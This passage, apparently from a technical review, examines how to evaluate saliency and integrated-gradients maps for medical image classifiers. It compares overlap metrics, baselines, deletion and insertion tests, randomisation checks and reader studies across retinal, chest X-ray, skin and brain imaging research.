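Precision, recall, IoU and Dice all require a threshold that separates highlighted pixels from the rest. To avoid choosing one, researchers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall and report the area under the curve. Some report the area under the ROC curve instead, which is the chance that a random lesion pixel has a stronger attribution than a random pixel outside the lesion. This area makes maps of small lesions look better than they are. If a map of a 700 by 700 pixel photograph highlights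 half of a 300-pixel haemorrhage and 1% of everything else, its false positive rate is only 1%, but its precision is about 3% because it highlights 150 pixels inside the haemorrhage and about 4,900 outside it.

### What a score has to beat

An IoU of 0.27 could be good or bad, depending on the baseline. The lowest baseline is chance. The expected precision of randomly chosen pixels equals the lesion's share of the image. In the 700 by 700 pixel photograph, 300 pixels are 0.06% of the image, so a precision of 0.375 is about 600 times chance. In a crop of 100 by 100 pixels around the haemorrhage, the share would be 3%, and the same precision would be only about 12 times chance.

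Chance is too easy a baseline for attribution maps when a disease has usual locations. A stricter baseline is a mask made by averaging the outlines from all the training patients, which uses nothing from the patient's own image. A map that matches the expert's outline less well than this mask is of little use for locating disease.

Two clinicians rarely draw the same outline, so the agreement between them sets a realistic upper limit for a map's score. They may even disagree about whether there is anything to outline. Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, excluded 2 of 73 annotated eye scans because one clinician's outlines contradicted another's grading. A map with a Dice score of 0.43 against the first ophthalmologist's outline of the haemorrhage is close to the limit if a second ophthalmologist's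 outline scores 0.5, but far from it if the second outline scores 0.85.

The last comparison is with a network trained to locate lesions. This network learns from outlines or boxes, while a classifier learns from one label per image, so the classifier's map can score lower and still be a good explanation. If it does score lower, the localization network is the better tool for a user who mainly wants to find lesions.

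### Chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight attribution methods against most of these standards. They trained classifiers for pneumothorax and pneumonia, then compared the maps with experts' outlines of pneumothorax on 246 X-rays and experts' boxes around pneumonia on 601. The networks trained to locate disease were a U-Net, which labels every pixel, and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes. They ran integrated gradients with 25 steps.

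| Source of the map | Pneumothorax, precision-recall area | Pneumothorax, ROC area | Pneumonia, precision-recall area | Pneumonia, ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | between 0.02 and 0.14 | 0.67 | between 0.16 and 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| XRAI, the best of the eight | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Average of the training marks | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
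| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The study plots the area under the precision-recall curve for integrated gradients but doesn't give the number. It was above the lowest score in the table but below that of the average mask, which is the same for every patient. By this measure, the average mask located the disease better than integrated gradients in both collections. Only XRAI beat the average mask in both.

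Averaging attributions over noisy copies of the image, the usual remedy for a noisy map, worsened agreement with the clinical findings. For pneumonia, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.79 to 0.61. Smoother maps are easier to look at, but these results give no reason to expect them to mark the diseased area more accurately.

Arun and colleagues also computed maps for a network with random weights. The trained network's integrated gradients maps agreed with the annotations better than the random network's on the pneumothorax X-rays, but not on the pneumonia X-rays (p = 0.83). Every precision-recall area in the table is higher for pneumonia than for pneumothorax, but this doesn't show that the pneumonia maps were better. The pneumonia annotations are boxes, which include healthy pixels around the disease and so are larger and easier to hit. The average mask also scored higher on pneumonia.

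Geiger and colleagues obtained similar results in their 2025 comparison of baselines. For pneumothorax, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.12 to 0.15 across a black baseline and the best alternatives. Even with a better baseline, integrated gradients stayed well below the U-Net's 0.40, though the comparison is rough because the X-ray collections differ.

The best-known comparison with human experts is by Saporta and colleagues (2022), who evaluated seven attribution methods on chest X-rays with several network architectures. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma classifiers, reports that Grad-CAM did better than the other methods in that comparison, but that all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. Coarse maps suit findings that fill a large part of the lung, so Grad-CAM's advantage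 doesn't apply to small findings such as microaneurysms.

### Bright and dark lesions in the retina

An average over all lesions can hide which types of lesion a map misses. González-Gonzalo, Liefers and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative augmentation of visual evidence for weakly-supervised lesion localization*, measured each type separately. They used 75 retinal photographs that their classifier had classified as referable. Four experts had marked the lesions, and the researchers kept the areas where the experts' average confidence was 75%.

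The evaluation counted lesions rather than pixels. The software took the strongest point of the map, drew a circle with a radius of 7 pixels around it, and counted a hit if the circle touched a lesion not already found. It then erased the circle and moved to the next strongest point. The score is the share of lesions found by the time the software has made an average of ten false marks per photograph. This is a lenient standard, because a doctor would find ten false marks tiresome.

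The study also introduced a way to bring out lesions that a first map misses:

1. Compute the attribution map and separate strong pixels from weak ones with Otsu's method.
2. Paint over the strong areas using the surrounding tissue.
3. Run the classifier on the altered photograph.
4. Repeat until the classifier no longer considers the photograph referable, or for at most 20 rounds.
5. Add up the maps from all the rounds, giving later ones less weight.

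This procedure is another way to address saturation. If an eye has 30 haemorrhages and the classifier needs only a few of them, painting over those few makes it respond to others. The table compares integrated gradients with guided backpropagation, the best method on average, before and after the procedure.

| Lesion | Integrated gradients, before | After | Guided backpropagation, before | After |
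|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Microaneurysms | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Hard exudates | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Soft exudates | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Integrated gradients found bright lesions better than guided backpropagation did, but dark lesions much worse. The same pattern appeared with a second network, Inception-v3. A black baseline would produce this pattern because it gives dark lesions little attribution. González-Gonzalo and colleagues describe the baseline as commonly all zeros but did not compare it with others, so this explanation is untested. Plain gradients, which need no baseline, showed no such split between bright and dark lesions.

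Repeated painting helped most with haemorrhages and soft exudates. For microaneurysms it slightly reduced the score of integrated gradients, which the researchers attribute to coarse and noisy maps. If the strongest pixels are noise, the software paints over healthy tissue, which gives no information about the lesions. Unlike the original map, the combined map shows what someone would have to remove before the classifier labelled the eye non-referable. This can include lesions that contributed almost nothing to the first prediction.

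The ranking changed with the disease. In photographs of age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina, integrated gradients had the highest average of the five methods before painting (0.68) and after (0.71). It found 98% of advanced lesions but only 37% of drusen, the small yellowish deposits typical of earlier stages.

Ayhan and colleagues trained groups of five networks to detect retinopathy in photographs and fluid from macular degeneration in cross-sectional scans. They compared averaged maps from 14 attribution methods with outlines on 81 photographs and 52 scans. Integrated gradients used 256 steps, so its results are unlikely to be due to using too few steps.

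| Task | Best method | Difference in mean Dice loss from integrated gradients | Rank of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | Guided backpropagation | 0.059 | 3rd of 14 |
| Macular degeneration | Guided backpropagation | 0.102 | 12th of 14 |

Dice loss is 1 minus a version of the Dice score that works with graded maps, so lower is better. Integrated gradients ranked third for retinopathy, but nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. One of them was the plain gradient, which takes a single backward pass instead of 256.

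Both retinal studies favour guided backpropagation, the method whose maps barely change when the trained weights in a network's upper layers are replaced with random values. It may outline lesions well because lesions have edges, whether or not the classifier used the lesions to make its prediction.

### Size, number and shape

Overlap scores penalise small position errors more heavily when the lesion is small. Suppose a microaneurysm covers 3 by 3 pixels and the map highlights a square of the same size, shifted one pixel right and one down. The squares share 4 of the 14 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 4/14 = 0.29. With the same shift, a 30 by 30 pixel haemorrhage would have an IoU of 0.88. An expert marking a lesion can easily be off by one pixel, so for the smallest lesions it makes more sense to count hits within a few pixels than to measure overlap.

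Large lesions dominate any score based on pixels. In a photograph with one haemorrhage of 2,000 pixels and 20 microaneurysms of 5 pixels each, a map that covers only the haemorrhage has a pixel recall of 95% but includes just 1 of the 21 lesions. If the map instead covers only the microaneurysms, pixel recall falls to 5%, although 20 of the 21 lesions are included. Which map is better depends on the task. For early screening it would be the second, but almost every overlap measure would score the first higher.

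Ayhan and colleagues found that the maps from their retinopathy networks were more like the second map. They highlighted mostly microaneurysms and hard exudates, and covered large haemorrhages and soft exudates partly or not at all. This is reasonable because the networks only had to separate healthy from diseased eyes, and a few small lesions are enough for that. Missing the large lesions still raises the Dice loss, since the outlines include them. Post-processing raised the loss further because it enlarged the highlighted areas to make them visible, which spread them over tissue around the tiniest lesions.

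The shape of the highlighted region matters because a classifier may need only the border of a lesion. If a round lesion has a radius of 20 pixels and the map highlights a ring 3 pixels wide just inside its edge, every highlighted pixel is in the lesion, so the precision is 1, but the IoU is only 0.28. Ayhan and colleagues saw such hollow highlights in large pockets of retinal fluid. A baseline that matches the fluid could cause them, but guided backpropagation has no baseline and left the same gap, so the networks probably relied on the edges.

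At the other extreme, a lesion can fill so much of the image, as in a close-up of a mole, that agreement between the map and the lesion means little. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila, 2024) reviewed 42 studies of skin lesion classifiers. Eighteen used maps merely to show that the classifier focused on the lesion or parts of it, and only 9 of the 42 measured the explanations at all. To learn something from a map of a close-up, one has to compare it with features inside the lesion, such as pigment networks and streaks, which dermatologists use to tell melanoma from harmless moles.

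### Thresholds

The threshold for keeping a map's pixels can determine which method performs best. Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, tested maps of mammograms that contained masses. They drew boxes around the highlighted regions and counted a mass as found if one of these boxes had an IoU of at least 0.125 with the mass's own box. They chose this low cutoff because a good classifier presumably attends to the borders and surroundings of a mass. The table gives the average share of masses found for different numbers of pixels kept.

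| Pixels kept | Grad-CAM | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Top 25% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Top 10% | 0.28 | 0.25 |

A paper could accurately report that plain gradients find more than four times as many masses as Grad-CAM if it used only the first row, or that Grad-CAM is slightly ahead if it used only the last.

Choosing the best threshold for each method is fairer, but it makes every method score higher than it would in practice. Ayhan and colleagues tuned the strength of their post-processing for each method, network and disease on the same outlines they used for scoring. A clinic has no outlines for its new patients and has to fix the setting in advance. The threshold should therefore be chosen on one set of annotated images and the method scored on another.

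The most recent measurement for retinopathy, by Biswas and colleagues in 2025, used the most lenient rule. They kept the top 3% of pixels for integrated gradients and the top 10% for Grad-CAM, and counted a lesion type as highlighted if at least one of these pixels overlapped with it. They had expected little overlap, because Grad-CAM is coarse and integrated gradients often highlights pixels beyond the lesion's borders. In one example, the Grad-CAM map had an IoU of 0.005 for exudates and 0.019 for haemorrhages.

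Among 238 correctly graded photographs of moderate retinopathy, the integrated gradients maps touched an expert-marked microaneurysm in 222 and the Grad-CAM maps in 194. Chance could produce counts this high, since a map that highlighted 3% of the pixels at random would touch at least one of 100 lesion pixels in 95% of photographs (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The integrated gradients maps also touched the optic disc, which is not a sign of retinopathy, in 234 photographs, and the Grad-CAM maps did so in 229. If any overlap counts as a match, attribution noise will usually count as success too.

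The reference marks can also be wrong. For a smaller collection, Biswas and colleagues used their own segmentation networks to outline the lesions. Among the 22 healthy photographs that the classifier graded correctly, this automatic check found highlighted haemorrhages in 18, but the researchers found none when they inspected the same maps by eye. They blame the weak segmentation networks, which marked normal tissue as lesions. Anyone who uses software instead of experts to get more reference marks should first measure how often it is wrong on healthy images.

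### Agreement and accuracy

It seems natural to prefer the classifier whose maps agree best with doctors. Parra, Ojeda and colleagues (2021) turned this agreement into a score in *A Trust-Based Methodology to Evaluate Deep Learning Models for Automatic Diagnosis*. They used photographs of ocular toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that leaves lesions and scars in the retina. For each diseased photograph that a network classified correctly, they computed an integrated gradients map and ranked the pixels by attribution. They then used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether pixels inside the ophthalmologist's outline tended to rank higher than the rest. The trust score is the share of these photographs that pass the test.

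| Network | Accuracy | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained from scratch | 75% | 0.67 |
| VGG16, pretrained | 97% | 0.21 |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 94% | 0.14 |

The least accurate network had by far the best score, so a hospital that chose by score alone would pick a network that misses a quarter of the infected eyes. Parra and colleagues conclude that doctors might find the predictions of the most accurate networks harder to trust, and they suggest considering trust when choosing a model.

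The test set was also small, with only 32 photographs. The reported sensitivities are consistent with 16 infected eyes, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.14 amounts to about six photographs. No doctor took part in measuring trust, and the researchers propose a study with ophthalmologists to validate the score.

The test could give a low trust score to an accurate network that recognises the infection from a small detail. It compares the ranks of all the pixels, so a few very strong ones hardly count. Suppose a lesion has 1,000 pixels, of which 20 hold all the strong attributions in the photograph, and the other 980 look like background. A random lesion pixel would then outrank a random background pixel 51% of the time. With 1,000 lesion pixels, that is usually too little to pass the test, although every strong attribution is inside the lesion and the same map would pass the pointing game.

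The method's printed formula assigns 0 when the p-value is below 0.05 and 1 otherwise. The paper's text describes the opposite and is almost certainly right.

### When the mismatch is the useful result

If a map highlights something outside the expert's outlines, the map may be noisy, or the expert may have missed something. Ayhan and colleagues noticed that their networks highlighted haemorrhages the annotators had left unmarked, perhaps because heavily diseased eyes contain too many to outline.

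The classifier may also respond to a real effect of the disease that experts don't outline. In the scans of macular degeneration, the maps highlighted the fovea, the pit at the centre of the retina, which fluid can deform. Ayhan and colleagues replaced parts of each scan with random noise, in an order set by either a map or the expert's outlines. They compared the methods once about 6% of the scan had been replaced. At that point, following integrated gradients had lowered the networks' output more than following the expert's outlines. Integrated gradients ranked 12th in agreement with the ophthalmologists but first in finding what the networks responded to. Part of its lead over the expert comes from the test's design, because where the outlined fluid covered less than 6% of the scan, the remaining parts were replaced in random order.

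The mismatch that matters most for safety occurs when the network relies on a shortcut. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) planted a known shortcut in chest X-rays by assigning a symbol to each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. In the training data, 81% of the images carried the symbols of all the findings present, 9% carried the symbols of the findings that were absent, and 10% had no symbols. The table shows how well an ordinary network trained on these images separated those with a finding from those without it, measured by the average area under the ROC curve across the five findings (0.5 is chance).

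| Training images | Test images without symbols | Symbol on images with the finding | Symbol on images without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| With symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

On unmarked X-rays, the network trained with symbols did as well as the one trained without them, so an ordinary test would not have revealed that it relied on the symbols. When the symbols were on the wrong images, it ranked almost every pair of positive and negative images in the wrong order. Further training on ordinary X-rays raised the area under the ROC curve only to 0.012.

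Palepu and Beam computed integrated gradients from a black baseline and averaged them over noisy copies of each image. In the resulting maps, the network trained with symbols appeared to rely only on the symbol when one was present. Such a map would be one of the most valuable in the study because it reveals this problem, but it would score near zero on every overlap measure because the symbol isn't a sign of disease.

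This result comes from an easy case, because the symbols were compact and, as Palepu and Beam acknowledge, the symbols' link to the labels was probably stronger than in typical data. A shortcut spread over the whole image, such as the X-ray direction that Janizek and colleagues studied, does not leave such a clear mark.

Shortcuts also arise without anyone planting them. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that models detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts. Palepu and Beam cite this work as evidence that laterality markers, the letters showing which side of the body is which, can become shortcuts. In skin images, Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues saw maps highlight colour patches, gel bubbles and ruler marks beside the lesion. They used attribution methods other than integrated gradients, so such findings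 don't depend on one method.

A missed lesion, a shortcut or noise can each cause a low agreement score, and the score alone doesn't show which is responsible. Someone has to look at what the map highlights outside the outlines, list the recurring objects and test them by editing the image. Reporting only the average IoU leaves this information out.

### Whether heatmaps help graders

A map can agree well with an expert's outlines without helping anyone read the image. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested the effect on readers by measuring graders' accuracy, confidence and reading time. Graders read retinal photographs without help, with the classifier's predictions, or with predictions and an integrated gradients heatmap. Biswas and colleagues describe the display as a greyscale photograph under a semi-transparent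 green heatmap.

The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that graders' confidence rose, especially when they had both the predictions and the heatmaps. Reading took longer at first, then became faster as they gained experience. A short trial of such a tool would therefore be misleading, because it would mainly cover the slow phase.

Sources disagree about the effect on accuracy. According to the same review, graders with heatmaps were more accurate than both unassisted graders and graders who had only the predictions. Arun and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that the heatmaps brought no further improvement over the predictions alone. The evidence that the heatmap itself helps is therefore weaker than the evidence that the classifier's assistance as a whole helps.

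Predictions and heatmaps together improved accuracy only for patients with retinopathy and reduced it for the others, so the overall effect depends on the share of patients with retinopathy in the sample. If the display raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for diseased eyes and lowered it by 2 for healthy ones, overall accuracy would rise by 1 point in a sample where half of the eyes are diseased, but fall by half a point where a quarter are. In the largest test collection that Biswas and colleagues used, 74% of the photographs showed no retinopathy, so a display that improves accuracy in a sample where disease is common could lower it in screening.

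A likely reason for the harm is that the map highlights some area even in a healthy eye. Biswas and colleagues examined the 22 healthy photographs that their classifier graded correctly and found that integrated gradients highlighted the optic disc in 13, the macula in 9 and other areas in 20. A grader who takes green areas for suspected lesions may raise the grade of a normal eye. Sayres and colleagues let the graders switch the assistance off, while NaIA-RD shows no circles when the prediction is negative. Omitting the circles protects healthy patients whom the classifier grades correctly, but a false alarm still comes with highlights that can make it look justified.

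## Testing whether the map reflects the classifier

Faithfulness tests investigate what the classifier used by altering the image or the network and recording how the output or the map responds. An expert's outlines show only where the disease is, and a grader's accuracy shows only whether a display helps. Medical studies seldom include faithfulness tests. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of methods for volumetric scans, found that most studies rely mainly on visual assessment. In *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, 62 of the 75 studies reviewed had not evaluated the robustness of their explanations.

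### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class probability after each removal. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9. With one map, removing the pixels a quarter at a time lowers it to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for an area of 0.28. With another map, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an area of 0.55. A lower score is better because the first map ranks the influential pixels higher. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better.

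The known weakness of this test is that a half-erased photograph is unlike any image the network was trained on, so the erasing itself may change the output. In the earlier example of a haemorrhage, the output was 2(0.6 − x). Painting the haemorrhage black raises the output from 1.0 to 1.2, so a map that correctly ranked it first would fail the test. Filling it with the brightness of healthy tissue lowers the output to 0, and the same map passes. Retraining the network on the altered images, as Hartley and colleagues did, removes the mismatch with the training data, but the network being tested is then different from the one used in the clinic.

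The two tests can also give conflicting results. They did when *EvalAttAI* (2023) used both to compare attribution methods, so the paper proposed a new measure.

Insertion tests can go badly wrong, as a medical example shows. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* started from fully blurred images, restored the pixels that each method ranked highest, and plotted the class probability against the amount of information in the image. A larger area under the curve is better.

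| Source of the ranking | Brain tumour MRI | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.705 | 0.683 |
| Guided IG | 0.536 | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | below 0.536 | 0.711 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies | below 0.536 | 0.639 |
| XRAI | 0.574 | 0.610 |

On the brain scans, a random ranking beat every attribution method. The study suggests that the random mask kept some critical regions by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an average over more than 1,300 images. A more likely reason is that scattered pixels reveal the layout of the whole image early, while a compact region leaves the rest blurred. If so, the test is biased against the compact regions that clustering and XRAI produce, and a fair comparison needs random regions of the same shape.

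### Infidelity

Infidelity checks whether the attributions predict the effect of small random changes. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, define it as

INFD = E[(e·g − (F(x) − F(x − e)))²]

Here e is a random change to the image, g is the list of attributions, and e·g is the sum of each pixel's change times its attribution. E is the average over many random changes. A score of zero means the map predicted every change in the output.

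This formula treats attributions as rates, but integrated gradients returns amounts. For F = 3x at x = 0.5, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 3 and the attribution is 1.5, and both are correct. Lowering x by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3. Multiplying that change in x by the gradient gives 0.3, for an infidelity of zero, while multiplying it by the attribution gives 0.15, for an infidelity of 0.0225. Using the average gradients, before the multiplication by x − x′, removes this unfair penalty. Small Gaussian noise also tests how the network behaves near the photograph, where a saturated output hardly changes, so it provides little evidence of what removing a whole lesion would do.

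### Sensitivity to small changes

Sensitivity is the largest change in the map that a small change in the image can cause:

SENS = max ‖g(x + e) − g(x)‖, over all changes e of size r or less

In practice, software tries several random changes to the image and records the largest resulting change in the map. Lower scores are better, but a map that never changes scores zero whether or not it is right. This favors the evenly spread maps of Entropy-Regularized IG. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong either, because if the network itself is sensitive to such changes, an accurate map has to change too.

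Some researchers have therefore begun to test the measures themselves. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) tries each measure on two cases with known answers. One is a simple model with perfect explanations. In the other, both the explanations and the predictions are random numbers, and any correct measure must indicate instability. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) compares well-trained networks with networks trained for only one or two passes through the data, to show that earlier robustness measures bias the evaluation. Its image datasets include chest X-rays.

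Hospitals also alter images, for example by compressing files or using different scanner settings. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues simulated such changes on skin images in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. Lowering the contrast reduced a ResNet50's accuracy from 91% to 90%, but its SmoothGrad maps had a structural similarity of only 0.62 with the originals. Grad-CAM++ maps, which are much coarser, had 0.95. Under JPEG compression, Grad-CAM++ was more stable by structural similarity (0.78, against 0.61 for SmoothGrad), but SmoothGrad was more stable by Euclidean distance (9.6 against 25.9, where lower is better). Compression also reduced accuracy to 77%, so some of the change in the maps was probably warranted. Repetto and colleagues tested eight methods on such networks, including integrated gradients, but did not list it among the four most robust,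 either here or under deliberate attack.

Their own measure suits clustered maps better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison. It averages each map over squares of 3 by 3 pixels, rescales it to add up to 1, and compares the two maps as probability distributions. As a result, the score changes little when a highlight moves by one pixel.

### Randomising the network

The tests so far alter the image, but Adebayo and colleagues altered the network. In one test, they randomised its weights, both block by block and in single layers. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a fresh network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A faithful map should change in both tests.

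Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, and guided backpropagation failed. Integrated gradients had mixed results, because the signs of the attributions changed with both random weights and shuffled labels, but the outline of the object remained. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

There are good objections to judging integrated gradients by this result. The first is that the method multiplies the average gradients by x − x′. With a black baseline, this makes attributions scale with brightness, so some of the photograph appears in the map whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues themselves found that the structure of the input dominates the gradient when the two are multiplied. Comparing the average gradients before the multiplication would show whether they are also insensitive to the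 weights.

Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to between −1 and 1 and acknowledge that this can hide completeness, the property that a map's attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). If F(x) − F(x′) is 2.0 for the trained network and 0.1 for the random one, the random network's attributions add up to a twentieth of the trained network's total, a difference that rescaling removes.

Third, a resemblance between the maps may reflect a real similarity between the random and trained networks. A convolutional network with random weights still combines neighbouring pixels and responds to edges, so a correct map of it can follow the same edges as a map of the trained network.

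Passing the test is also weak evidence. A map made of fresh random numbers would change each time and pass. The test can identify a method that ignores the network, but it can't rank methods that use it. For pneumonia X-rays, Arun and colleagues found that even agreement with expert marks did not distinguish the trained network's integrated gradients maps from a random network's.

### Eleven methods on medical images

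Kowsar and colleagues ran most of these tests together on 11 methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, occlusion, and six forms of integrated gradients. They applied the methods to a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and the image half of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions. The images came from ImageNet and from ten of the standardised medical image collections in MedMNIST. Using only correctly classified images, they scored each method on deletion, insertion, infidelity, sensitivity and two "localization" measures.

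For each collection and network, they ranked the 11 methods on every score and averaged the ranks. Lower is better, and a middling method would average about 6. Each cell lists the average ranks for ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, in that order.

| Method | CT | Eye | Microscopy | Skin | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 6.1 / 6.2 / 6.5 | 4.9 / 5.1 / 4.1 | 5.9 / 7.7 / 4.9 | 7.5 / 8.7 / 7.0 | 5.5 / 5.5 / 4.5 |
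| IG over noisy copies | 6.2 / 6.2 / 7.2 | 5.5 / 5.3 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 7.1 / 7.1 | 6.0 / 7.7 / 7.0 | 7.0 / 3.7 / 4.7 |
| IDGI | 6.2 / 6.2 / 6.5 | 6.0 / 6.8 / 6.0 | 4.8 / 6.5 / 6.8 | 4.7 / 5.2 / 6.5 | 6.8 / 9.0 / 8.3 |
| Blur IG | 4.8 / 5.8 / 7.9 | 4.7 / 6.8 / 5.1 | 6.2 / 6.3 / 6.0 | 6.3 / 5.5 / 5.8 | 6.2 / 5.8 / 6.0 |
| Guided IG | 5.8 / 7.4 / 5.4 | 6.6 / 5.8 / 5.9 | 6.1 / 6.8 / 6.3 | 6.3 / 6.5 / 7.0 | 7.2 / 5.8 / 5.5 |
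| IG along random directions | 6.5 / 6.4 / 5.7 | 6.4 / 8.7 / 7.8 | 6.2 / 7.1 / 7.9 | 9.0 / 7.0 / 9.0 | 6.5 / 6.2 / 6.5 |
| Plain gradients | 4.8 / 5.4 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.0 / 6.8 | 4.2 / 6.2 / 5.7 | 6.3 / 4.5 / 5.3 | 3.8 / 6.0 / 5.7 |
| Best of the 11 | 4.8 / 4.0 / 4.2 | 2.3 / 2.7 / 4.1 | 4.2 / 3.1 / 4.4 | 4.2 / 3.8 / 2.8 | 3.8 / 3.7 / 4.0 |

Ordinary integrated gradients ranked first in only one of the 15 combinations of network and image collection, CLIP with eye images. Plain gradients ranked above it in 10 of them, and averaging it over noisy copies of the image improved its rank in only four. With all the collections combined, SmoothGrad ranked first for ResNet-50, Grad-CAM for ViT-Base and occlusion for CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that nobody should choose a method without testing it on the network and kind of image in question.

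They also found that infidelity scores hardly differed between methods, while sensitivity scores differed a great deal, and that a good score on one did not imply a good score on the other. But they had rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This removes the signs and units that infidelity depends on, which may partly explain why the infidelity scores were so similar.

The general conclusion is sound, but the individual ranks are too unreliable to guide a choice of method. Averaging ranks hides how large the differences are. In the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, all 11 methods had deletion scores between 0.389 and 0.391 for tissue images with ViT-Base, yet they were still ranked from first to last. For breast ultrasound images with ResNet-50, integrated gradients had a deletion score of 0.80 and plain gradients 0.92. The network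 stayed confident as the image was deleted, so the score mostly measures how the network responds to blank images.

The "localization" scores are further insertion tests and use no expert annotation. They start from a blurred image, restore the top-ranked regions, and record either the network's confidence or whether it predicts the right class. The two scores are identical in many of the supplement's tables, although they should measure different things, so the average rank appears to count one result twice.

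The images also make the study less informative about small lesions. Kowsar and colleagues enlarged small images to 224 by 224 pixels, which doesn't restore lost detail. They excluded both chest X-ray collections because of severe class imbalance and unstable scores. According to the supplement, the ResNet-50 assigned essentially every retinal photograph in the test set to a single class, and all 11 methods scored exactly 0.500 on localization for these images. The ultrasound results come from a test set of only 156 images.

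The main table also differs from the supplement. For skin images with ResNet-50, integrated gradients has an average rank of 7.5 in the main table but 5.67 in the supplement, which matches the six scores published there. The top-ranked method also changes, from guided backpropagation in the main table to occlusion in the supplement. The noisy-copy version uses 25 copies with 50 steps each in the main paper, but 5 copies with 25 steps in the supplement. Even without these discrepancies, readers should be cautious, because integrated gradients along random directions, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound, outranked the ordinary version in three of the 15 combinations.

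### Testing the metrics on brain scans

When the scores disagree, researchers have to decide which to trust. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), published in *Medical Image Analysis*, examined seven metrics by applying them to eight attribution methods from three families: gradient-based methods, input attribution, and methods that decompose the output layer by layer. The study covered two prediction tasks and several network architectures, using brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease.

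The validation had three levels:

1. **Clinical relevance.** Do maps that score well match independent evidence? The study used voxel-based morphometry (a statistical comparison of local tissue volume), associations with the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' assessments.
2. **Architecture.** Does the metric measure the quality of the explanation, or mainly which network produced it?
3. **Practicality.** How much computation does the metric take, and how stable is it?

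Many conventional metrics had a negligible correlation with the clinical evidence, and architecture often confounded them. Only one of the seven metrics, which the study calls the Robustness score, did well at every level. Unlike the sensitivity test above, it measures how similar the maps remain when training starts from different random weights.

That result is useful for research on disease, but it doesn't establish the score as a test of faithfulness, because maps score higher on the first level when they agree with clinical evidence. A stable map can also show a shortcut. If the network that Palepu and Beam trained on X-rays with planted symbols were retrained several times, the copies would very probably all learn the symbols, and their maps would agree closely. A map that only traced the edges in the scan would be stable too, since the edges don't depend on training.

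Tests of stability across training runs and randomisation tests therefore work best together. A good map should stay much the same when the network is retrained on the same task, and change when its weights are randomised. An edge detector passes only the stability test, and random noise passes only the randomisation test.

A more direct check is to test attribution methods on tasks where the source of the predictive information is already known. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) constructed such tasks from about 45,000 brain scans, using sources such as a localised anatomical feature. They report systematic failures of common attribution tools. This approach needs no half-erased images, but the network may still use something correlated with the intended source, so a highlight elsewhere isn't always an error.

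### A protocol for a cleaned map

All these studies score the map that the attribution method produced. A doctor who sees circles or outlines is looking at something else, so the tests have to run again after the cleaning. For a retinal photograph with clustered pixels, the following sequence covers the main risks:

1. Fix the threshold and clustering settings on other photographs.
2. Paint over the clustered regions with the colour and texture of nearby healthy tissue. Run the classifier and record the fall in the logit.
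3. Restore the photograph, move the same shapes to random places in the retina, paint over those and record the fall. Repeat this 200 times.
4. Restore the photograph again and paint over only the highlighted pixels that the clustering discarded. Compare the result with painting over equally many pixels scattered at random.
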